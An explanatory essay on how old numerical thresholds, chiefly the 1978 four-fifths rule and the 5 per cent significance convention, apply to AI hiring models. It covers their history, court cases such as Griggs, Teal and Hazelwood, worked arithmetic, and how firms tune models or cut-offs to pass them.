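# Old numerical thresholds in AI rules and how firms game them

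## What a numerical threshold does in a legal rule

A numerical threshold is a fixed number in a rule that separates two outcomes, such as lawful and unlawful, or exempt and open to inspection. Lawmakers and companies now apply several thresholds to artificial intelligence that officials and statisticians chose for other purposes. The best known is the four-fifths rule, which helps identify hiring practices that may discriminate. Four US agencies issued it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Hiring software also relies on the 5 per cent convention of statistical significance, and rules on chips and large models use limits on computing power that come from export control. Anyone with the right data can check whether a threshold has been met, and a firm that knows the threshold can aim for it.

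Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 100 men and 100 women, and the model selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who are selected, is 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. Dividing the women's rate by the highest group's rate, here the men's, gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. Under the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and its three partner agencies, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". Courts call this disparate impact, meaning disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral practice. The model passes because its ratio is not below four-fifths, although the guidelines' wording covers only ratios less than or greater than four-fifths, not a ratio of exactly four-fifths. If the model selected one woman fewer, the ratio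 would fall to 0.78 and the model would fail, even though 199 of the 200 applicants would get the same result.

### Rules and standards

A bright-line threshold settles a question without requiring judgment. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the speed limit to explain how such rules differ from what lawyers call standards. A 65-mile-per-hour limit is a rule, and a driver going 66 has broken it whatever the weather or traffic. A law that tells people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, and a judge applying it has to consider the weather, the traffic and anything else that bears on reasonableness. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to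 interpret and apply.

Whoever sets a threshold in advance cannot foresee every case, so the rule will forbid some harmless conduct (overinclusion) and permit some harmful conduct (underinclusion). Korobkin concludes that rules work best where disputes are frequent and similar, because a single rule then suits most of them. Employers make selection decisions constantly, but those decisions can be dissimilar. A promotion exam for firefighters has little in common with a résumé screen for accountants, and there is no obvious reason why one ratio should suit both.

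Few rules are pure, however. A speed limit becomes a little more like a standard if courts sometimes excuse a driver who speeds to get a sick friend to hospital, so Korobkin treats rules and standards as ends of a spectrum. The four-fifths rule was not a pure rule to begin with. The agencies apply it only "generally", and they may act on smaller gaps or disregard larger ones that rest on a handful of applicants. A program that returns "pass" at 0.80 and "fail" at 0.79 omits all of these qualifications.

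### Trigger, safe harbour or verdict

Some numerical thresholds, such as speed limits, decide liability. Once the police prove how fast a driver was going, the question is settled. Other thresholds only trigger a closer review, which may end with no violation found.

A number can also mark a safe harbour, which *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) defines as a provision under which particular facts comply with the law and bring no penalty. Morse's example in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) is E-Verify, the US government's electronic check on whether a new employee may work. A worker whom the system does not clear has not broken any law and may only need other proof, perhaps a green card. Morse worries that people forget this. Being outside a safe harbour shows little about whether someone has broken the law, yet risk-averse intermediaries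 may treat everyone outside it as a lawbreaker. Software vendors and auditors are intermediaries of this sort, since they apply a number on behalf of a client who will bear the legal consequences.

The four-fifths rule acts as a trigger below its threshold and offers something like a safe harbour above it, though a limited one. If an employer's whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the EEOC and its partner agencies will usually neither expect the employer to justify each component nor take enforcement action over one. This commitment covers only the agencies' own discretion, and courts have not accepted it as a limit on what private plaintiffs can prove. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim review the case law and find that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for disparate impact.

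Crossing a numerical threshold can be enough to start a lawsuit without proving a violation, and confusing the two can do real damage. In New Haven, Connecticut, white firefighters outscored others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Nobody disputed that the gap was big enough to start such a suit. But in Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court (2009) described that first stage as "a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity" and nothing more, far short of strong evidence that the city would have lost. The city had itself broken the ban on intentional discrimination by discarding the results on the basis of race.

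The opposite mistake is to treat passing the threshold as proof of compliance. Raghavan and Kim report that vendors of predictive software sometimes cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance, which it has never been. An employer who relies on that claim may not ask whether the model predicts anything about the job or whether a fairer one was available, but a court would still ask both questions.

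### Where the number sits in a disparate-impact case

Those questions go back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before 1965 the company let Black employees work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. The pass mark approximated the national median score for high school graduates, so the tests would screen out about half of all graduates. Neither test measured the ability to learn any particular job at the plant.

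The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives, and that an employer could not keep a requirement that excluded Black applicants unless it was related to job performance. Duke Power could not show this, because white employees hired without diplomas before the requirement were doing their jobs well and winning promotions.

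The Court set no numerical threshold in the opinion. It referred only to requirements that disqualified Black applicants at a "substantially higher rate". In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. In an earlier EEOC case, 58 per cent of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, against 6 per cent of Black candidates. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives impact ratios of about 0.35 and 0.10, both below any plausible threshold. The Court therefore didn't need to specify one, since the exact number matters only in closer cases.

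In 1989 the Court made these suits harder to win by leaving the plaintiff to persuade the judge that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991 and wrote the sequence of proof into the statute. The amended text, in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964), sets out three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Lawyers call this first showing a prima facie case.
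2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", a burden that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), now reads as a very light one.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

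None of the three steps contains a number. Lawyers who argue about four-fifths or 5 per cent are arguing about what evidence is enough at step one. The employer whose model selected 39 women fails the four-fifths test but can still win the case by proving that the model predicts job performance, unless a fairer and equally good model turns up. The employer whose model selected 40 can still be sued despite passing the test.

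In practice, step one matters more than its place in the sequence suggests. An employer who faces a prima facie case must pay for lawyers and for studies of whether the selection method works, and Raghavan and Kim argue that this gives employers a strong reason to shape their practices to avoid one. They add that very few plaintiffs win at step three. Step one, the only step where a number is useful, is therefore also where an employer can end the dispute most cheaply.

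### Chance and size

Evidence at step one has to account for chance, because even a perfectly even-handed process will rarely select exactly the same share of two groups, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large, and by convention "rarely" means less than 5 per cent of the time. Statistical significance does not give the probability that the employer discriminated or identify the cause of the gap.

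A gap has practical significance if it is large enough to matter to the people who apply. The impact ratio is one rough measure of the gap's size, and it does not account for chance.

The four-fifths test and a test of statistical significance can easily disagree. In the opening example, with 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women selected, the ratio of 0.78 fails the four-fifths test, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant by the conventional standard. If the employer instead selects 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, the ratio is still 0.78, but the odds of such a gap arising by chance drop below one in a million. If a very large employer selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 49,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.98, which few people would call a serious disparity, but the gap is far too big for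 chance to be a likely explanation. Raghavan and Kim find that courts weigh both considerations and follow no fixed formula, which is little help to a firm that wants a single figure to build into software.

### From data to scores to decisions

A machine-learning model is a program that relies on internal settings learned from data rather than on instructions someone wrote out. For hiring, the developer supplies records of past workers or applicants along with an outcome, such as a performance rating, and a training procedure adjusts the settings until the model's predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. When a new application arrives, software converts the résumé, questionnaire or recorded video into data points, and the model combines them into a score, often an estimate of how likely the person is to succeed in the job. Someone at the employer or the vendor then chooses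 a cut-off, and applicants who score above it go forward.

The impact ratio therefore depends on both the model and the cut-off. If a cut-off of 60 lets through 50 men and 39 women, the ratio is 0.78. If a cut-off of 58 lets through 55 men and 44 women, the ratio is 0.80. The model and the ranking of applicants are the same in both cases, but the first cut-off fails and the second passes. Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-offs for men and women or for different racial groups, but that ban does not stop them from moving a single common cut-off until the ratio looks better.

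### Compliance and gaming

Threshold gaming means meeting the number in a rule without serving the purpose lawmakers set it for. Korobkin gives the example of a town that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after ten at night. A man plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour who is trying to sleep. He could easily shut the window or put on headphones, but the rule gives him no reason to. The rule may even lead to more noise, if people who used to play music more quietly come to see 99 decibels as their entitlement.

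An employer can change its conduct because of a threshold without gaming it. Suppose the employer with the ratio of 0.78 finds that its model gives higher scores for an unbroken work history, which lowers many women's scores and doesn't predict job performance. It removes that factor, the number of women who pass rises from 39 to 43, and the ratio rises to 0.86. Even if it acted only from fear of a lawsuit, it has done what the EEOC and its partners wanted, since under their guidelines employers should prefer the procedure with the lesser impact when two are about equally valid. A competitor with the same model keeps the factor and lowers the cut-off from 60 to 58, which raises its ratio to 0.80. It then interviews the twenty highest scorers, who are the same people as before, so no woman's chance of a job has improved.

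Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in which developers run a set of statistical tests on a finished model, remove the data that contribute to any gap between groups, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. Firms present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, but it may also be a way to prevent any plaintiff from establishing a prima facie case. The steps look the same either way, so motive is a poor test of gaming. It is more useful to check whether the gap has narrowed at the point where people actually get or lose jobs.

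Organizations commonly respond to thresholds outside employment law too. US charities face heavier reporting duties once their income passes a certain line, and *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information* (Marx, 2018) estimates that the average charity near the line will reduce its reported income. An outsider cannot tell from the reported figure alone whether a charity raised less money or recorded it differently. An impact ratio just above 0.80 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

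Firms would still behave strategically if a word such as "reasonable" replaced the number. A later article that builds on Kaplow's and shares its main title, *Rules versus Standards*, examines regulators who do not know what compliance costs a firm. Under a standard, a large firm knows that the regulator will try to infer those costs from its conduct, so it has a reason to do too little now in the hope of a more lenient requirement later. A clear rule, fixed in advance, removes that incentive. However, *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) argues that vagueness can help a weak regulator. Firms learn fairly precisely how much they can get away with when a state fails to enforce a rule, but they are less sure what to conclude when it fails to enforce a standard, so some may go on complying.

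## The four-fifths rule and its arithmetic

### From California to the federal guidelines

The four-fifths figure in federal law came from California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practices Commission appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing to update its guidance on how employers choose staff, and in October 1972 the commission published the committee's definition of an "adverse effect". The definition required both a difference between the groups' rejection rates that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level and an acceptance rate for the protected group below 80 per cent of the rate for everyone else. At 80 per cent or above there was no adverse effect "by definition", however large the sample. The committee did not explain in its text why it chose 80 rather than 75 or 85.

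California used the significance test to deal with chance and the 80 per cent line to excuse gaps that were real but modest. The federal office that polices government contractors endorsed an 80 per cent rule in 1974. According to *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984), an article on statistics in discrimination cases, the significance test lost support because compliance officers had trouble performing it properly in the field. The article credits this history to three people, including David Rose, who ran the Justice Department's employment section when the federal guidelines came out, so the account is a recollection, though Rose was well placed to know.

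By the end of 1976 federal agencies were using two conflicting sets of guidelines on employment tests, and the Carter administration wanted one. The EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* took effect that September, after more than 200 organizations and individuals had commented on a draft. In their introduction the agencies called four-fifths a "rule of thumb" and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination. They intended it to keep their enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies. They argued at some length for having a rule of thumb but gave no argument for setting it at four-fifths.

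### The text and its exceptions

The rule is in section 4D of the guidelines, most of which consists of exceptions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on impact* (2010), a gap too small to fail the test can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's own actions have discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from a group's underrepresentation in its workforce.

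The following year the agencies published answers to common questions in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). In one example, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the white rate gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and the agencies found an indication of adverse impact only for American Indians. A ratio of exactly 0.80 therefore passes, which section 4D had left unclear. The agencies also said that the rule does not allow 20 per cent discrimination, because the ratio provides only a basis for "an initial inference" and other evidence can prove discrimination at any ratio.

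Employers could generally skip any group that made up less than 2 per cent of the local labour force. They had to compare men with women and racial groups with each other, but not, say, Black women with white men. The agencies thought that a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. That may usually be true, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer selects 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. It has selected 80 men and 80 women, and 80 white and 80 Black applicants, so both ratios are 1.0. Yet it has selected Black women at only three-fifths the rate of white women.

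The Labor Department's copy of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 16 June 2026.

### What a pass was worth

Employers cared about the ratio because an employer whose process had an adverse impact had to change the process or, in most cases, validate it by producing evidence that it measured or predicted job performance. The EEOC and its partners accepted several kinds of evidence. An employer could show a statistical link between test scores and later performance. It could show that the test sampled the job, as a typing test does for a typist. Or it could identify a trait the job depends on, such as leadership, and show that the test measured it.

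Statistical validation studies were expensive and hard to do well. William Enneis, the EEOC's senior psychologist and the main author of its earlier guidelines, testified in the 1970s that he knew of only three or four that met all the requirements. The only one whose cost he knew, a study of about 200 bus drivers, cost roughly $400,000. Around the same time, industrial psychologists estimated that 200 to 300 people in the country were qualified and available to do validation work.

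An employer whose tests had no adverse impact did not have to validate them. Psychologists who commented on the draft guidelines feared that this would encourage employers to use invalid tests that produced acceptable ratios. The agencies reworded the section but kept its substance, and in 1979 the EEOC and its partners confirmed that an employer could eliminate the impact instead of validating the test. They added that employers have economic reasons to want tests that work. They do, but an employer may not know whether its test works, and an employer with a ratio of 0.80 had no duty under the guidelines to find out.

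### High selection rates and low ones

The rule is much stricter for selective employers than for unselective ones. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 per cent and 73 per cent. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with 0.81. But if 1,000 Black people apply to each, the first employer hires 5 fewer of them than it would at its rate for white applicants, and the second hires 170 fewer.

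Because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, the gap it allows grows with the highest group's selection rate. If that rate is *p*, another group passes with a rate as low as 0.8*p*, so the largest allowed gap is 0.2*p*. At that gap, the other group's rejection rate is (1 − 0.8*p*)/(1 − *p*) times the highest group's, a multiple that rises steeply as *p* approaches 100 per cent.

| Highest group's selection rate | Lowest passing rate for another group | Largest passing gap, in percentage points | Other group's rejection rate, as a multiple of the highest group's |
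|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 1.004 |
| 20% | 16% | 4 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 72% | 18 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 19.8 | 20.8 |

The last column shows a second difficulty. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates generally gives a different ratio. The employer that hires 90 per cent of white applicants and 73 per cent of Black applicants rejects 10 and 27 per cent, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be turned away. The selective employer rejects 98 and 98.5 per cent, which is almost no difference. Rejection rates therefore show a larger disparity at the employer that passes the four-fifths test than at the one that fails it.

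Adverse impact can reasonably be measured by counting either the people selected or the people rejected. Counting selections seems natural for a job with few openings, while rejections matter more for a background check that nearly everyone passes. The EEOC and its partner agencies illustrated the problem with a hypothetical ban on hiring anyone with an arrest record. If the ban would disqualify 10 per cent of Hispanic people nationally and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people, the selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent and their ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies said they would still find adverse impact, because the figures came from a very large sample and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

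Courts in the 1970s treated figures like these inconsistently. *What Happened in Hazelwood* gives the numbers from two cases. In one, a railway's ban on applicants with criminal convictions excluded 174 of 3,282 Black applicants and 118 of 5,206 white ones. The court found an adverse impact, with a selection ratio of 0.97 and a Black rejection rate 2.3 times the white rate. In the other, 248 of 277 Black clerks and 453 of 469 white clerks passed a telephone company's promotion test. The gap was wider by both measures, with a selection ratio of 0.93 and a Black failure rate three times the white rate. Yet the trial court did not consider the difference substantial, and the company won again on appeal.

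### Small numbers

With few applicants, the ratio can depend on a single decision. Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, so the firm fails the test with respect to women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group. No choice of five people from these twenty would pass, because five hires cannot be split more evenly than three and two.

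Larger pools reduce the problem slowly. Suppose an employer fills its jobs at random. With 100 men, 100 women and 20 jobs, it will fail the four-fifths test, against one sex or the other, about 48 per cent of the time. With 1,000 of each and 200 jobs it will fail about 9 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 of each and 2,000 jobs it will practically never fail. Small numbers can also hide a real disparity. If each man has a 12 per cent chance of selection and each woman only 8 per cent, the true ratio is 0.67, yet with 100 applicants of each sex the women's observed rate will reach four-fifths of the men's about a third of the time.

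The EEOC and its partner agencies offered a simple remedy for the false alarms in one of their 1979 answers. Their example is an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If one of the white hires had been Black instead, the Black rate would have been 20 per cent and the white rate 18.75 per cent. The agencies said it is generally wrong to demand a validation study or take enforcement action when one different choice would reverse the result like this, unless the lower rate continues long enough to form a pattern. This check takes a few seconds, requires no statistical training, and would remove many of the silliest false alarms.

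### Who applies

The ratio also depends on who applies, which an employer can partly control. Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. It then advertises widely to women who would not normally have considered the job. Another 100 women apply, many of them less qualified, and the employer hires 20 of them as well as the original 36. It has hired more women, but only 28 per cent of those who applied, so the ratio drops to 0.70. A competitor with a reputation for treating women badly attracts only 20 female applicants, all very determined, and hires 10. If it also hires 40 per cent of its male applicants, its ratio is 1.25, and it passes with less than a fifth as many female hires.

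This is why section 4D makes exceptions for special recruiting and for employers who discourage applicants. Something similar happened in Washington, D.C., where the police department urged Black residents to take its entrance test even if they doubted they would pass. Their pass rate fell, as *What Happened in Hazelwood* recounts, and the Supreme Court declined to treat the disparity as evidence of intent to discriminate. The case was about the Constitution's ban on deliberate discrimination, so the Court did not decide how to adjust a ratio for recruiting. The guidelines give no formula either, so an investigator has to judge what a normal applicant pool would have looked like.

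### One stage or the whole process

Most employers choose staff in several stages, and small gaps at each stage multiply. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women face a questionnaire, a test and an interview, and 60 per cent of the remaining men and 51 per cent of the remaining women get through each stage. The ratio at each stage is 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 216 men and about 133 women remain at the end, so the overall ratio is 0.61 (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), well below 0.8.

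The guidelines deal with this by starting from the overall result. But a company that supplies one of the three screens may have data only on that screen. It can honestly report a ratio of 0.85, and so can the suppliers of the other two.

Starting from the overall result creates the opposite problem, because a good final figure can hide a bad stage. An employer might keep a written test that screens out a large share of Black applicants for no good reason, then offset this by hiring more of the Black applicants who pass. While the guidelines were being drafted, employers argued that a fair "bottom line" should be enough. Civil rights groups and some unions objected that this could leave discriminatory conditions in place, and employee representatives argued that equal opportunity is an individual right, so hiring some members of a minority does not excuse discrimination against others. The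 EEOC and its partners decided, as a matter of how to use their own resources, that they would usually leave such an employer alone. Section 4C of the guidelines makes exceptions, such as when a test keeps Black workers in the jobs to which an employer once restricted them, or when courts have already rejected the requirement in similar circumstances, as they had with minimum height and clean arrest record requirements.

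The Supreme Court took up the underlying legal question in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required state employees who wanted permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. Of the candidates whose race was on record, 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates passed. The pass rates were 54 and 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white candidates, so the overall promotion rate, or "bottom line", was 23 per cent for Black candidates and 14 per cent for white candidates.

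Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the statute protects individuals, and that someone who loses an opportunity because of a discriminatory exam gains nothing when other members of the same group are promoted. An employer therefore could not defend such an exam by pointing to a good final figure. The agencies could keep their bottom-line policy, but employers could no longer assume that it would protect them from lawsuits by anyone else. A cautious employer therefore has to examine both the individual stages and the overall result.

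### The rule in court

Judges have considered the ratio without letting it decide cases. In a footnote to *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that the four-fifths rule had drawn technical criticism and "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". According to Raghavan and Kim's review of the cases, one federal appeals court has described the rule as not legally binding, and another wrote in 2010 that it "has not been particularly persuasive" as something plaintiffs must show. Some plaintiffs have failed to establish a prima facie case despite a ratio below 0.80, usually because the samples were small.

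In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an appeals court found a prima facie case against an employer that had satisfied the four-fifths rule. Boston tested its police officers' hair for drugs, and Black officers tested positive more often than white officers. Nearly everyone in both groups passed, so the ratio of pass rates was close to 1, well above the four-fifths threshold. The court relied instead on the statistical significance of the gap, and wrote that courts should not treat the rule as "generally decisive". The four-fifths ratio can hardly detect a disparity when selection rates are this high, and a court that relied on it would have had no reason to ask whether the hair test was accurate.

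Watkins and colleagues conclude that the four-fifths rule is not an appropriate test in court at all, since judges give more weight to significance tests. That slightly overstates the case, because some courts still use the ratio as a rough guide to whether a statistically significant gap is also large enough to matter, which is close to its purpose in California in 1972.

### The case for a crude rule

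In 1978, some employers and professionals wanted a test of statistical significance instead of the four-fifths rule, while some civil rights groups thought the rule would permit unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and its partners rejected both positions. They argued mainly that most employers do not hire, promote or assign enough people in most jobs for a significance test to be much use.

The agencies had a point. If an employer hires 5 of 20 men and 1 of 20 women, it has selected men at five times the rate of women, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 18 per cent of the time. An agency that waited for significance at the 5 per cent level would have to ignore this employer. The four-fifths ratio is 0.20, which is at least a reason to ask for another year's figures. But the ratio is least reliable for small employers, so the agencies' argument works only if an investigator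 treats the ratio as a reason to look further.

That was a reasonable way for an enforcement agency to work. Anyone with a count of applicants and hires can calculate the ratio in a minute without a statistician. The ratio measures the size of a gap, which a significance test does not. Mistakes also do fairly little harm when the only consequence is that an official opens a file. The official can dismiss a false alarm after seeing how few people were involved, and someone the agency overlooked can still file a complaint. These safeguards disappear when a developer trains a model to meet the ratio, because nobody then considers the exceptions.

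Some early accounts of the rule left out its exceptions. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, one of the first quantitative critiques, appeared in *Management Science*. Its abstract says disproportionate impact "will be concluded" whenever a ratio is below four-fifths, omitting the agencies' qualifier "generally."

Legal scholars disagreed about what to do instead. Elaine Shoben argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 that replacing the rule with a significance test would eliminate its flaws. *What Happened in Hazelwood* replied that significance tests rest on assumptions, such as random sampling, that hiring rarely satisfies. It argued that a finding of discrimination should require both a significant gap and a ratio below 0.80, and maintains that the federal rule had always meant this. That is hard to reconcile with the 1979 answers in which the EEOC and its partner agencies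 said that calculating significance was not usually necessary. The article dismisses those answers as "confusing to the point of incoherence".

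## The 5 per cent convention and its arithmetic

Critics such as Elaine Shoben wanted to replace the four-fifths rule with a test of statistical significance, but such a test also needs a threshold. The usual one, 5 per cent, comes from a handbook for scientists published more than fifty years before the Uniform Guidelines.

### Fisher's convenient limit

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, the British statistician Fisher (1925) explained how to judge whether a result differs from what chance would produce. He measured differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely results typically scatter around their average. If results follow a bell curve, about one in three will fall more than one standard deviation from the average by chance alone, one in 22 more than two, and one in 370 more than three.

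A normally distributed value falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean one time in twenty. Fisher wrote that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit" for calling a result significant, and then rounded the limit to two standard deviations. He gave no reason in that passage for preferring one in twenty to one in ten or one in fifty.

*On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* credits Fisher with the first formal statement of the 5 per cent criterion but finds that he was restating older conventions. Earlier statisticians worked in "probable errors", each about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and Fisher noted that three probable errors are about equal to two standard deviations. The 5 per cent line is therefore close to three probable errors, a round number in a unit that scientists no longer use.

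Fisher's purpose was modest. A researcher relying only on the statistics would follow up a false lead just once in 22 trials, and doing so would waste some work. He also warned that small effects would go unnoticed when there were too few data, and that changing the significance standard would not fix this. Many later users of the 5 per cent threshold have overlooked that warning.

### From grand juries to teachers

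The word "significantly" entered US employment law before any number did. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that a test selected people in a racial pattern "significantly different" from that of the applicants. Scherer, King and Mrkonich point out in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that the Court did not explain whether it meant this in the statistical or the everyday sense.

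The U.S. Supreme Court supplied a number two years later in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about how Hidalgo County, Texas, chose people for grand jury service. Mexican-Americans were 79.1 per cent of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years. A random draw would have produced about 688. The Court calculated the standard deviation as √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The probability of this happening by chance was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. In a footnote, the Court gave the general rule that, for "such large samples", a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

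The rule did not affect the result, since 29 standard deviations would have exceeded any limit the Court might have chosen. It is also looser than it sounds, because on Fisher's figures a limit of two standard deviations produces about seventeen times as many false alarms as a limit of three.

Ruling out chance did not establish what had caused the shortfall. The federal trial judge suspected that the commissioners who picked the jurors had favoured their own social class. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought they were unlikely to have discriminated against Mexican-Americans, because three of the five were Mexican-American. Besides the statistics, the majority relied on the county's highly subjective selection method and the state's failure to call the commissioners to explain their choices.

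Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same measure to employment in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Hazelwood, a suburban district near St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with the whole St. Louis area, where 15.4 per cent of teachers were Black. At that rate, Hazelwood would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, and it fell short by more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to exclude the city of St. Louis, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 per cent, which implied about 23 Black hires and a shortfall of less than two standard deviations.

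Both calculations used the same hires, so the result depended on the choice of labour market. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to make that choice. It also said it did not mean to suggest that "precise calculations of statistical significance are necessary". Both cases were about deliberate discrimination, where ruling out chance helps to show intent. Neither opinion considered whether the same limit suited a disparate-impact claim.

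Justice Stevens's dissent in Hazelwood contains an early appearance of the 5 per cent figure. One of his law clerks had calculated that, even on the district's preferred comparison, a random draw would produce a disparity that large only about 5 per cent of the time. A one-sided test, which counts only shortfalls of Black teachers, gives the same figure, while a two-sided test, which also counts equally large surpluses, gives about 9 per cent. Fisher had mentioned the "little confusion" that these two ways of counting can cause, and here the results for the same 15 teachers fall on different sides of the 5 per cent threshold.

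According to Scherer and colleagues, courts have since relied more often on the 5 per cent level, or 1.96 standard deviations, than on "two or three" standard deviations, though no threshold is mandatory. Raghavan and Kim list 10 per cent and 1 per cent among the other cut-offs courts have used.

### The two-proportion z-test

The Court's method in Castaneda compares one group's numbers with a known share of the population. An employer or auditor who has records of applicants usually wants to compare two groups directly, and a common way to do this is the two-proportion z-test:

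z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The numerator is the observed gap. The denominator estimates how much the gap would typically vary by chance if both groups had the same underlying selection rate. The result, z, is the gap measured in standard deviations. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level.

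Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The combined rate is 0.25, so p(1 − p) is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Multiplying by (1/100 + 1/100) gives 0.00375, and the square root of that is about 0.061. Dividing the gap between the two rates, 0.10, by 0.061 gives a z of about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 10 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

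The next table repeats the calculation with more and fewer applicants, then for an employer with selection rates of 50 and 48 per cent.

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths test | 5 per cent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | Fail | Pass |
| 30% and 20% | 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | Fail | Pass |
| 30% and 20% | 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.2 | Fail | Fail |
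| 50% and 48% | 100 | 0.96 | 0.3 | Pass | Pass |
| 50% and 48% | 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 | Pass | Fail |
| 50% and 48% | 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 28 | Pass | Fail |

The formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small groups. With ten men and ten women, it puts the probability of a gap this wide arising by chance at about 61 per cent. The true figure is 100 per cent, because three and two is the most even split possible. For small numbers, analysts can use Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on the bell curve.

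### How sample size decides the result

If the selection rates stay the same, z grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so a hundred times as many applicants makes z ten times as large. An employer with rates of 50 and 48 per cent passes the significance test with fewer than about 4,800 applicants in each group and fails it with more, even if it treats every applicant the same way. With rates of 50 and 49 per cent, the dividing line is about 19,200.

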